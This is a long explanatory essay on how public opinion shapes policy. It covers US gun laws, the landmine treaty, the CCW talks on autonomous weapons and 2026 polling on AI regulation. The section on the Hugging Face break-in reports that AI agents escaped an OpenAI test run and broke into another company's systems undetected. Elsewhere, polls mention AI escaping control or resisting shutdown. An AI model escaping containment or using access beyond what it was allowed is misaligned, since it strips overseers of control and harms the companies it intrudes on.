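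Nevada's voter-approved measure had no effect until the legislature passed a replacement in 2019, because the FBI declined to run the extra checks and the state's attorney general called the measure unenforceable. In Maine, the legislature required checks on advertised sales in 2024, a few months after a gunman killed 18 people in Lewiston. In 2025, about 63 percent of Maine voters approved a law that lets families ask a court to take guns from a dangerous relative. The shooting seems to have prompted changes that years of strong public support in polls had not.

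### The 2022 law and what became of it

Congress passed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act after two shootings in May 2022, at a supermarket in Buffalo and an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas. The Senate vote was 65 to 33, and Joe Biden signed the act on 25 June. Of the fifteen Republican senators who voted for it, four were retiring and nine others would not face voters for at least two years. Only two were on the ballot that November, and both won.

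The Act added a search of juvenile records for buyers under 21 and extended a ban on gun ownership to more people convicted of domestic violence against a dating partner. It made gun trafficking a specific federal crime and funded mental health services and state programmes. It widened the definition of a gun dealer, so more sellers have to run checks. Before 2022 people needed a licence only if the main purpose of their sales was "livelihood and profit," but now they need one if they sell "to predominantly earn a profit."

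The Act did not require universal background checks, which the House had passed in 2019 and 2021 but the Senate had never voted on. It also left out a ban on assault weapons and a higher minimum age for buying rifles. Its supporters got the ten Republicans they needed to reach 60 votes by dropping universal background checks, the most popular proposal.

The Biden administration then tried to broaden the effect of the new definition. In 2024 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which licenses dealers, issued a rule listing conduct that would make someone a presumed dealer, such as repeatedly reselling guns within 30 days of buying them. Within a month of the rule taking effect, a federal court in Texas blocked its enforcement against several states and gun groups. In September 2025 a court in Alabama found that the agency had exceeded its authority.

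Under Donald Trump, the agency agreed with the critics. In *Revising Regulations Defining “Engaged in the Business” as a Dealer in Firearms* (2026), ATF proposes to repeal the presumptions. It objects that the Biden administration "began to approach a system of universal background checks" by regulation, and that the rule had not produced the expected increase in licensed dealers. ATF is nevertheless appealing a ruling against the rule because it wants to keep some practical provisions, according to Knighton's *Cekada Explains ATF's Appeal of 'Engaged in the Business' Rule Decision* (2026). The wider definition in the Act itself remains law.

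Other parts of the Act are still taking effect. Since 27 November 2026, gun businesses have been able to run FBI checks on employees who handle firearms (Parsons, 2026, *FBI Finalizes Rule for Gun Shop Employee Background Checks*). These checks are voluntary, and the FBI took more than four years to write the rule.

The courts could undo much more than the 2024 rule. On 19 November 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *United States v. Deare* that the Second Amendment covers the sale of guns as well as their possession. It told a lower court to reconsider a challenge to the requirement that dealers hold a licence. The challenge may still fail, but federal background checks depend on licensing because only licence holders have to run them. If the Supreme Court ruled against the requirement, Congress could not restore it by passing another law.

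## Landmines and autonomous weapons

American gun control groups sometimes got around the Senate by taking their proposals to state voters. In 1997, campaigners against landmines and a group of middle-sized countries similarly got around the major military powers by leaving a forum where any government could block a ban and writing a treaty elsewhere. The campaign against autonomous weapons, which began in 2013 with some of the same organisations, has used many of the same methods but has not won a treaty.

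### How the mine ban left the consensus forum

An antipersonnel mine explodes when someone steps on or touches it, sometimes decades after the war ends. In the mid-1990s the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) estimated that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month, most of them civilians. Six aid, veterans' and human rights groups had formed the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992.

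Governments first discussed the landmine problem under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. In May 1996 they agreed to tighten the rules on where and how armies could lay mines, but did not agree to a ban.

In October 1996, Canada hosted a meeting of about 50 governments that favoured a ban. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed the meeting by inviting them back in December 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. Austria wrote the first draft, and other supporters, including Norway, Belgium and South Africa, hosted talks or recruited more governments. The final negotiations, held in Oslo in September 1997, allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, so no single country could block the treaty. In December,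 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty, often called the Ottawa Treaty. It bans its members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring antipersonnel mines.

### Did the public demand the ban?

Gallup International surveyed about 20 countries in 1996 and found majorities for a ban on landmines. American support was among the lowest, at about 60 percent. But there is little sign that many people based their vote on the issue, and the governments that led the negotiations faced no electoral threat over it.

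Organised advocacy had more influence. In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), the political scientist Richard Price credits the campaign with supplying evidence about casualties, embarrassing reluctant governments and linking mines to an old rule against weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Governments that wanted to keep mines then had to justify them. Campaigners also worked directly with friendly diplomats, and some joined their countries' delegations.

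Victims made the argument easy to understand. Survivors who had lost limbs spoke at conferences, and photographs of injured children needed no technical explanation. Diana, Princess of Wales, walked through a partly cleared minefield in Angola in January 1997 and died the day before the Oslo talks opened. Her visit brought landmines enormous publicity, but it can't have started the negotiations, because it came three months after Axworthy's invitation. It may have helped governments already moving towards a ban to agree on one.

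The campaign also had a good military argument. A 1996 ICRC study of mine use in 26 conflicts since 1940 concluded that mines had rarely affected the outcome of a war and had often injured the troops who laid them. Dozens of serving and retired officers endorsed the study. In the United States, 15 retired commanders signed an open letter calling a ban militarily responsible. They included Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War. With this support, a defence minister could give up mines without seeming to leave the country unprotected.

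### Why the United States stayed out

Bill Clinton called for the eventual elimination of antipersonnel mines in 1994, and about 60 senators sponsored a bill in 1997 to stop new American deployments. At the Oslo treaty talks, his negotiators asked for an exception for South Korea, where mines helped defend the border with the North. They also wanted to keep the antipersonnel mines that protect American anti-tank mines, and to delay some of the treaty's obligations for nine years. The other governments refused, partly because one exception would have invited more. Clinton announced that the United States would not sign.

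The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the treaty, though they had supported the partial test ban in 1963 after Kennedy bargained for their consent. Clinton would also have needed 67 senators to ratify it, more than had sponsored the bill. The proposal therefore failed in Washington despite support from the public, a Senate majority, many retired generals and most American allies.

The treaty may still have affected American behaviour. The United States has hardly used antipersonnel mines since 1991, and Barack Obama limited their use to the Korean peninsula in 2014. But without a treaty obligation, each president could set a new policy. Donald Trump lifted the limit in 2020, Joe Biden restored it in 2022, and in November 2024 Biden sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, a member of the treaty.

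### The countries that left

Five countries on NATO's eastern side have withdrawn from the Mine Ban Treaty: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined, and their governments said they needed every available means of slowing an invasion. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and does not let a country complete a withdrawal while it is at war.

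The withdrawals met little resistance at home. Finland's parliament voted 157 to 18 to leave, and Lithuania's voted 107 to 0. Finnish polls before the decision found that more people supported leaving than opposed it. The parliamentary votes are weaker evidence of public opinion than the polls, since they show only that politicians of nearly every party saw little risk in supporting withdrawal.

Public opinion and policy moved in the same direction, but both were probably reacting to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the heavy use of mines there, so the match is not clear evidence that governments were responding to the public. Mines were as dangerous to civilians as they had been in 1997, but fewer people now believed that these countries could do without them. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty it had helped to create, so a border with Russia was not enough by itself to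 make a country leave.

### What people think of autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It differs from a drone whose pilot chooses each target. Opponents call these weapons "killer robots," though most existing ones are drones, missiles or gun systems.

The most widely cited polls on autonomous weapons come from the research company Ipsos, which described the weapons and asked people how they felt about using them in war. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019) reports that opposition averaged 61 percent in December 2018, up from 56 percent in January 2017, although the second survey added countries. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) again found 61 percent opposed, this time across 28 countries, with 21 percent in favour. India was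 the only country with majority support, at 56 percent. Two thirds of opponents said machines should not be allowed to kill, and 42 percent worried about technical failures.

These majorities extended to countries that were developing the weapons. In 2018, opposition was 60 percent in China, 59 percent in Russia and 52 percent in the United States, according to Amnesty International. The Chinese and Russian figures are less reliable as national estimates because Ipsos' online samples in both countries are more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. Human Rights Watch (2021), a co-founder of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, acknowledges that the campaign commissioned the surveys.

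Europeans also supported a treaty. In October 2019, 73 percent of people YouGov polled in ten European countries said their own government should work towards an international ban. None of the ten governments was doing so at the time, according to Human Rights Watch (2019). By November 2026 two of them, Belgium and Ireland, were among the seven sponsors of a proposal to negotiate binding rules. Both had moved towards the majority's position, though seven years of lobbying and diplomacy could explain the change as well as the polls could.

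Ipsos told people that the weapons would act "without human intervention" but not why an army might want them. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on these weapons at the Pentagon, tested how people respond when given a reason. His *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016) describes two survey experiments that randomly assigned American adults different accounts to read. People were significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. They were much more willing to use the weapons when doing so would protect American troops.

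Horowitz was partly responding to a legal argument. The Martens clause, an old provision in the law of war, protects people under "the dictates of the public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers. Campaigners cite their polls as evidence that autonomous weapons violate that conscience. But if opposition falls when respondents think about soldiers' lives, a poll that doesn't mention soldiers is weak evidence of what the public conscience requires. An experiment that mentions soldiers but not the civilians a machine might kill by mistake is arguably just as incomplete.

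Gallup's 2025 survey, conducted with the non-profit Special Competitive Studies Project, found a similar shift. It found that 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39 percent supported it, but support rose to 53 percent when the question supposed that other countries had developed them first. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) points out that American defence officials describe competition with China in the same terms. Gallup's second question may have prompted people to change their answer, but Horowitz's experiments avoid this problem because they compared separate groups.

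People are firmer about keeping a human involved in the decision to kill. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), a Morning Consult survey conducted for an advocacy group in March 2026, 75 percent of Americans agreed that lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment. Asked whether AI weapons should ever decide on their own to take a life in war, 57 percent said no and 29 percent said yes. These questions did not mention a rival or a threatened soldier either.

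Many people also support an option between a ban and full acceptance. In Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), for the think tank ITIF, 49 percent of Americans wanted their country to research AI-controlled weapons but not deploy them, and only 21 percent favoured deployment. A government could satisfy that plurality for years while building everything it needed to deploy the weapons quickly.

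### Votes in New York, vetoes in Geneva

CCW members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to write, by consensus, a set of elements for a possible agreement "without prejudging its nature," which left open whether it would be binding. The experts revised a draft over three years under a Dutch chair. In September 2025, 42 countries declared that the draft was good enough to start negotiations, and by September 2026 more than 70 agreed (Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026)).

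The UN General Assembly, which can adopt resolutions by majority vote, was more supportive. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 with 152 votes. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* reports that support rose to 166 votes in December 2024. A year later the vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). These resolutions are not binding, and a government can vote for more discussion without accepting limits on its own forces.

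The number of votes against stayed at five between 2023 and 2026, but three of the five countries changed. When an Assembly committee voted on the first resolution in 2023, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia opposed it (CADE, *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*). On 29 October 2026 the same committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge CCW members to begin negotiating. Russia and Belarus voted no again, joined by the United States, Israel and North Korea, and China abstained (the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず*, 2026).

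In early September 2026 the CCW experts finally agreed on a text, which AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. It covers weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, unless the person planning the attack chooses the specific target and the moment. Under the text, armies should limit the types of target, the duration and the area of an operation, and should be able to switch the weapons off where feasible. It rules out passing responsibility to a machine, but omits the two bans the ICRC wanted most, on weapons that target people and on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict.

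UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. The CCW's five-yearly review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites the campaign's count of 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The table compares the main proposals with the decision, using the conference documents that 日本時事新聞 summarises.

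| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Compromise put to the conference | A new binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument whose legal status remains open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

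The United States argued that countries could adopt a non-binding document immediately and update it as technology changed. It also said that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia said existing law was enough.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the compromise proposal weakened during the week. A clear majority had supported negotiating a protocol by 2028. On the last night, the protocol became an instrument combining binding and voluntary rules. The first draft of this change kept a presumption that the instrument would be a protocol, but the next draft removed it. At about two in the morning, supporters offered to drop any commitment to binding rules if the experts could negotiate "prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly objected to those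 words and to "negotiate." By half past three, both had been removed, and the experts' task was to "elaborate" an instrument. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the official decision contains the wording he describes.

The conference ended on the morning of 21 November 2026 with a decision that gives the experts until 2028 to write the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as calling this a "significant achievement," while ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree a clear mandate to negotiate. The experts have a more definite job than before, since their last mandate covered only the elements of an agreement. But they must still reach their recommendation by consensus, so Russia and the United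 States can still block it.

### Why one campaign won a treaty

Autonomous weapons are more central to governments' defence plans than landmines, which were mostly marginal. A drone that can find its own target keeps working when an enemy jams its radio link, and one operator can launch many at once. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names the United States, Russia and Israel among the large arms producers that opposed binding rules. Their militaries expect the weapons to matter in future wars, and no equivalent of the 1996 ICRC study has persuaded them otherwise.

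The leading military powers, the United States, Russia and China, also stayed out of the mine ban. The treaty still changed a great deal, because Britain, France, Germany and many other signatories destroyed the mines they owned. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States, Russia, China and Israel would leave several of the main developers free to continue. 日本時事新聞 argues that such a treaty would restrict Japan but not the weapons of its neighbours North Korea, China and Russia.

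This helps to explain why supporters have stayed in the CCW for 12 years, whereas the mine campaign left soon after its 1996 disappointment. Supporters hoped the developers would accept the same rules. But staying has an unusually serious drawback. Russia can stop other governments from writing rules that it would never have had to follow, since a CCW protocol binds only the countries that join it.

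Autonomous weapons also have few visible victims. Activists told the Associated Press that armies in a few conflicts have deployed drones that can strike targets on their own, but not widely. The cause of a mine injury is clear, but if such a drone kills civilians, outsiders may not be able to tell whether a person or a program chose the target.

A weapon can be banned without visible victims, however. In 1995 the CCW banned laser weapons designed to blind people before any army had used them in war, so the campaign had no photographs of blinded soldiers. The CCW decides by consensus and later failed to ban mines and autonomous weapons, but the major powers accepted the laser ban because they did not much want the weapon. Together with the recent withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty, this suggests that perceived military value matters more than images or public opinion, although three kinds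 of weapon are too few to separate these influences with confidence.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could still leave the CCW and negotiate through the General Assembly, as supporters of the nuclear ban treaty did. The 163 votes in October suggest that many governments would take part, though a lot of them might not sign a ban. The mine treaty shows that such an agreement can influence countries that haven't joined, but American presidents gave up little by restricting mines. They would give up much more by stopping development of autonomous weapons while Russia and China continued, and Gallup's poll suggests that most Americans would not want them to stop in that case.

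## What polls on AI show and how firm the majorities are

Americans are firmer about rules for AI in general than about autonomous weapons. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Gallup's partner in the survey, the Special Competitive Studies Project, had no obvious reason to want that answer, since Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, founded it to help the United States compete with China in technology.

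Polls over the following year repeatedly showed similar majorities for AI rules. These majorities are about as large as those for background checks and for New START's limits, so their size alone is a poor guide to what governments will do. It helps more to know which policy people had in mind and whether they would still favour it after hearing an argument against it.

### Pace and regulation

News organisations and universities repeatedly polled the public about AI in the weeks before the November 2026 elections. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) and *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) report two Reuters/Ipsos polls. The fourth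 survey is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The table adds Gallup's earlier question for comparison.

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, late September 2026, 2,140 adults | How fast is AI developing in the United States? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026, 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
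| Quinnipiac, late September 2026, 1,202 adults | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development? | 86% in favour, 9% against |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026, registered voters | Should the government regulate AI more strictly? | 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans in favour |
| Gallup, 2025, adults | Keep safety rules and develop AI more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% go faster |

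More people accept slower AI development in exchange for safety standards than call a slowdown good in itself. But about a third of respondents in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll were unsure or didn't answer, which left few who objected to slowing down.

The tradeoff in these questions is also small. Quinnipiac and Gallup told people that rules might slow AI down, but if 64 percent already think AI is moving too fast, many respondents would welcome that. Pollsters would test support harder by mentioning higher prices or the loss of a large local employer.

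People agree much less about who should write the rules. In Gallup's survey, which let people choose more than one answer, 54 percent wanted the government to write them and 53 percent wanted companies to agree on a shared set. Seventy-two percent wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, and 48 percent wanted the government to test them. A Fox News poll of registered voters also found little agreement on who should regulate AI (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

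Legislators have to name a regulator in a bill, even though pollsters can leave it out of a question, and few of the candidates have much public trust. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup found that 27 percent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly in 2026, down from 31 percent a year earlier. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well.

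### Rules, a pause or a ban

People who support rules on AI don't necessarily want to stop its development, but some polls that ask directly about a halt do find majorities for one. A poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which has campaigned for a pause since 2023, found that just under two thirds of American adults favoured an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. In September 2026 the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal in Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (AI that surpasses human thinking and can resist being shut down). More than two thirds agreed with the proposal, according to Common Dreams.

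Fewer people choose a halt when a milder option is available. Quinnipiac offered four options for what AI companies should do about the pace of development. Thirty percent of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Adding these together gives the headline that nearly eight in ten Americans want to slow or stop AI, but most of that group chose slowing down.

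The most detailed test of these preferences is AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. It relied mainly on forced-choice questions, which make people pick between a policy and a stated alternative. The main questions compared three approaches to the most advanced AI:

- Mandatory standards would make companies adopt safety and security measures, including some to stop AI from helping to create bioweapons or escaping human control.
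- A temporary ban would bar systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe.
- No regulation would leave users responsible for any illegal activity.

Voters preferred standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8, and to the ban by 66 to 21. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 to 17. If the institute asked everyone all three questions, at least 42 percent of voters (63 minus 21), or two thirds of those who chose the ban over no regulation, backed it only when standards were not an option.

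| Poll | What people could choose instead of a halt | Support for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Disagreeing with the proposal | More than two thirds |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Not supporting a pause | Just under two thirds |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No regulation | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Slowing down, among other options | 30% |
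| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory standards | 21% |

These polls defined a halt differently, so their figures are not exactly comparable, but the drop is too large for small differences in wording to explain. Between a fifth and a third of Americans seem to prefer a halt to milder restrictions, and about another third would accept one if the alternative were doing nothing.

Polling on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, shows the same pattern. In the June survey, 57 percent of respondents would rather ban a local data centre than allow one with no AI-specific rules. Support for the same ban fell to 38 percent when the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to meet safety, security and transparency requirements, with retraining for workers. The easiest way for a legislator to defeat a ban could therefore be to propose some rules.

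In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. This seems to conflict with the other results, because it is a conditional ban. Since 66 percent preferred standards to a temporary ban, at least 48 percent held both views if everyone answered both questions (82 plus 66, minus 100). They may think AI smarter than humans is much further off than AI slightly more powerful than today's. But people also tend to agree with statements that an interviewer reads to them, especially on subjects they haven't thought about.

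### Sponsors and samples

The AI Policy Institute, which published polls of contested House and Senate races earlier in 2026, wants regulation. *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, its release on the polls, quoted Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, as saying "that's why we need AI legislation now."

According to the June report, most of the questions set each policy against its strongest objection, but the main ones seem gentler than that. Opponents of regulation argue that it would delay new medicines and help China catch up, yet the no-regulation option, as the institute describes it, included no promise of faster progress or a lead over China. The standards option mentioned bioweapons and loss of control, which almost everyone wants to prevent. The 78 to 8 result is therefore probably close to the most support that standards could get.

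Two narrower questions were closer to the real political dispute. Respondents preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 percent to 22, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24. Donald Trump announced voluntary rules on 29 September 2026, after a lunch with AI executives. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that the executives agreed to outside safety assessments and tighter internal controls, in place of new federal rules.

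The institute also asked about preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws. Only 16 percent would bar states from regulating AI altogether. The institute reports that 70 percent want states to keep some authority, but that figure combines the 50 percent who would let states act only until Congress passes a law with the 20 percent who would let states set their own rules indefinitely.

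The sample is another reason for caution, because the respondents had signed up for online surveys. Weighting can correct for their age or education, but not for every difference between people who volunteer for surveys and people who don't. Concern about AI in this sample rose from 41 percent among voters under 35 to 73 percent among those 65 and over. AP-NORC, which draws its respondents from a randomly recruited panel, found more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 and over, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. The questions differed, but not by enough to explain why concern rose 32 points with age in one poll and fell with age in the other. The institute's figures for small groups are probably less reliable than its overall results, which resemble those of Quinnipiac and Gallup.

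The poll most favourable to AI is HarrisX's July 2026 survey of 2,011 registered voters. Barrab's *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* reports that 56 percent had a favourable view of AI and 36 percent an unfavourable one. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, only 11 percent said AI was having a positive effect on society, 39 percent said it was having a negative one, and the other half were unsure or didn't answer. A month later, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that a majority had a negative view.

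These results don't necessarily conflict. Someone who finds a chatbot useful at work can like AI and still think it harms society, and HarrisX also found that 72 percent believed AI could reduce the time people spend on repetitive tasks. People can like a product and want the government to regulate it, as they do with cars and medicines. But 50 percent of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll gave no clear answer, which suggests that many Americans have not made up their minds about AI as a whole.

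### When the question mentions China

Support for autonomous weapons rose by 14 points when Gallup asked people to suppose that other countries had built them first. Polls on AI safety in general have shown no shift that large. In Fox News's December 2025 poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid advances "to stay ahead of countries like China." In the September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23 percent said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world.

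These results are close to those of a question that didn't mention competition between countries. In the 2025 Axios Harris 100 Poll, 77 percent wanted businesses to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23 percent favoured rapid advances, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*. Comparing separate polls gives much weaker evidence than randomly assigning people different questions, as Horowitz did with autonomous weapons, but it suggests that naming a rival is not enough by itself to eliminate the majority for caution.

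Most Americans want both safe AI and a US lead in the technology. Seventy-nine percent told Gallup that it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 69 percent told Quinnipiac that staying ahead of China was important. When asked to choose, most pick safety, but that option is described as developing AI "responsibly," which few people will say they oppose.

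A pause would test this preference much more than a safety standard would. American companies could meet a standard and still keep their lead, but a pause might let Chinese companies overtake them, as Trump has argued. In the 1950s, more Americans supported a mutual test ban than an American halt alone. That gap and the weapons result suggest that support for a pause would fall if respondents were asked to assume that China would keep developing AI. An agreement with China might restore some of that support. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 55 percent of voters wanted to coordinate AI standards with allies and 26 percent did not, a smaller majority than for most domestic rules.

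### Jobs, electricity and loss of control

People who want AI regulated worry about different things. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84 percent of registered voters called AI a threat to American workers, compared with 74 percent for foreign competition, 73 percent for large corporations and 60 percent for illegal immigration. Sixty-two percent worried that AI could escape control and endanger humanity's future, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the poll.

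Quinnipiac found that 73 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own.

An earlier survey in the same series, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covered everyday worries in more detail. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults by telephone in March 2026. Seventy percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, although only 30 percent of employed people were concerned that AI would make their own jobs obsolete. Sixty-four percent thought AI would do more harm than good in education.

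Sixty-five percent of adults opposed an AI data centre in their community. Of these opponents, 72 percent gave electricity costs as a reason, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. Opponents who cited electricity costs made up about 47 percent of all adults.

Each worry leads to a different kind of law. A legislature can respond to fears about jobs with retraining or taxes, to fears about electricity bills with new rates for large users, and to fears about children with age limits or restrictions on AI in schools. None of these laws would require a company to test whether its most advanced model could evade human control, and such a test would not lower electricity bills.

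A government can therefore respond to public concern about AI without restricting the development of more powerful systems, much as Eisenhower addressed fears of fallout without limiting the number of tests. Campaigners for controls on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, still have direct evidence of public support. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important government priority, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Respondents could rate every priority highly, so the poll doesn't show which one they would give up.

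### After the break-in at Hugging Face

Several events in 2026 are a good test of whether dramatic events change public opinion on AI. In July, AI agents escaped a controlled test run by OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models. Neither company knew at first. In September, a researcher at Anthropic, another leading AI company, publicly resigned over the danger to humanity, and several companies called for slower development.

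The best comparison comes from a question that Quinnipiac asked three times. In April 2025, 44 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. The figure was 55 percent in March 2026 and 53 percent in September. The rise therefore came before the break-in, and the small fall afterwards is well within sampling error. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 56 to 70 percent, and the share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69 to 74 percent.

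Other measures moved a little after July. The share of Americans in Reuters/Ipsos polls who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September. That was the highest since the question was first asked in March, but a three-point change in samples this small could be due to chance. Opposition to a local data centre rose from 65 percent in March to 72 percent in September, which is more than chance would usually produce. But a break-in by AI agents gives people little reason to oppose a nearby data centre, and electricity prices had also risen since March.

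The daily-life question may also understate the effect, because someone can become more afraid of a distant catastrophe without expecting AI to do them more harm in an ordinary week. Opposition to the government's use of AI to choose military targets rose from 49 percent in August 2025 to 57 percent in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll. But that increase took place over more than a year, and Quinnipiac had already found 51 percent opposed in March.

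### How much AI matters to voters

The events of the summer got people's attention. In September, 69 percent of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. That is close to public awareness of the test ban talks in 1963 and well above awareness of the Senate's 1999 vote on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, although people may exaggerate how closely they follow the news.

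Three quarters of voters in the AI Policy Institute's June survey expected AI to become a more important political issue. By the autumn, according to Claims Journal, many candidates from both parties were campaigning against the expansion of AI. They evidently thought this would win votes, though much of the anger they were responding to was about data centres and electricity prices.

Salience is harder for an issue to achieve than attention, because it depends on how people rank the issue against others. A poll asking for the single most important problem would make people choose between AI, the cost of living, immigration and health care. The October Reuters/Ipsos poll put AI ahead of immigration, but only as a threat to workers. Someone can agree that AI threatens more jobs than immigration does and still choose a candidate because of immigration.

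Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI, accepts that AI is not most Americans' top issue, and he told Reuters in October that it shouldn't be. His view carries some weight because campaigners usually have more reason to exaggerate public interest in their cause than to understate it.

In Quinnipiac's March poll, 45 percent of adults said they knew a good amount or a great deal about AI, and 19 percent said they knew hardly anything. Half of those who claimed to know a great deal were very concerned about AI, compared with 31 percent of those who knew hardly anything. This counts against the idea that people worry because they know little about AI, or that their worry would disappear as they learned more. But people were rating their own knowledge of the technology, and someone who knows how to use a chatbot may not know what a safety standard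 would require.

### Republicans, Democrats and Trump

AI has not yet divided the parties as deeply as gun control has, but the gap between them varies by question. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans supported a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, a gap of five points. The gap was 19 points on stricter regulation in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll. AP-NORC found a gap of 22 points on the pace of development, with 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans saying AI was developing too fast. The gap was 26 points on limiting the construction of data centres, which 69 percent of Democrats and 43 percent of Republicans supported.

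The partisan gap is widest on subjects where Trump has taken a public position. He opposes slowing AI down and has promoted data centres as essential to competing with China, but has not campaigned against off switches. Cues from political leaders could produce this pattern, but so could other differences between the parties. For instance, Democrats care more about the environmental harm AI might do, while Republicans care more about economic growth and competition with China.

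It is too early to say that the parties are moving apart. Gallup found a nine-point gap between them in 2025 on keeping safety rules, and the gaps on regulation and pace in 2026 were larger, but the questions were different. Part of the division also predates the summer's events. In March 2026, 49 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans told Quinnipiac they were very concerned about AI.

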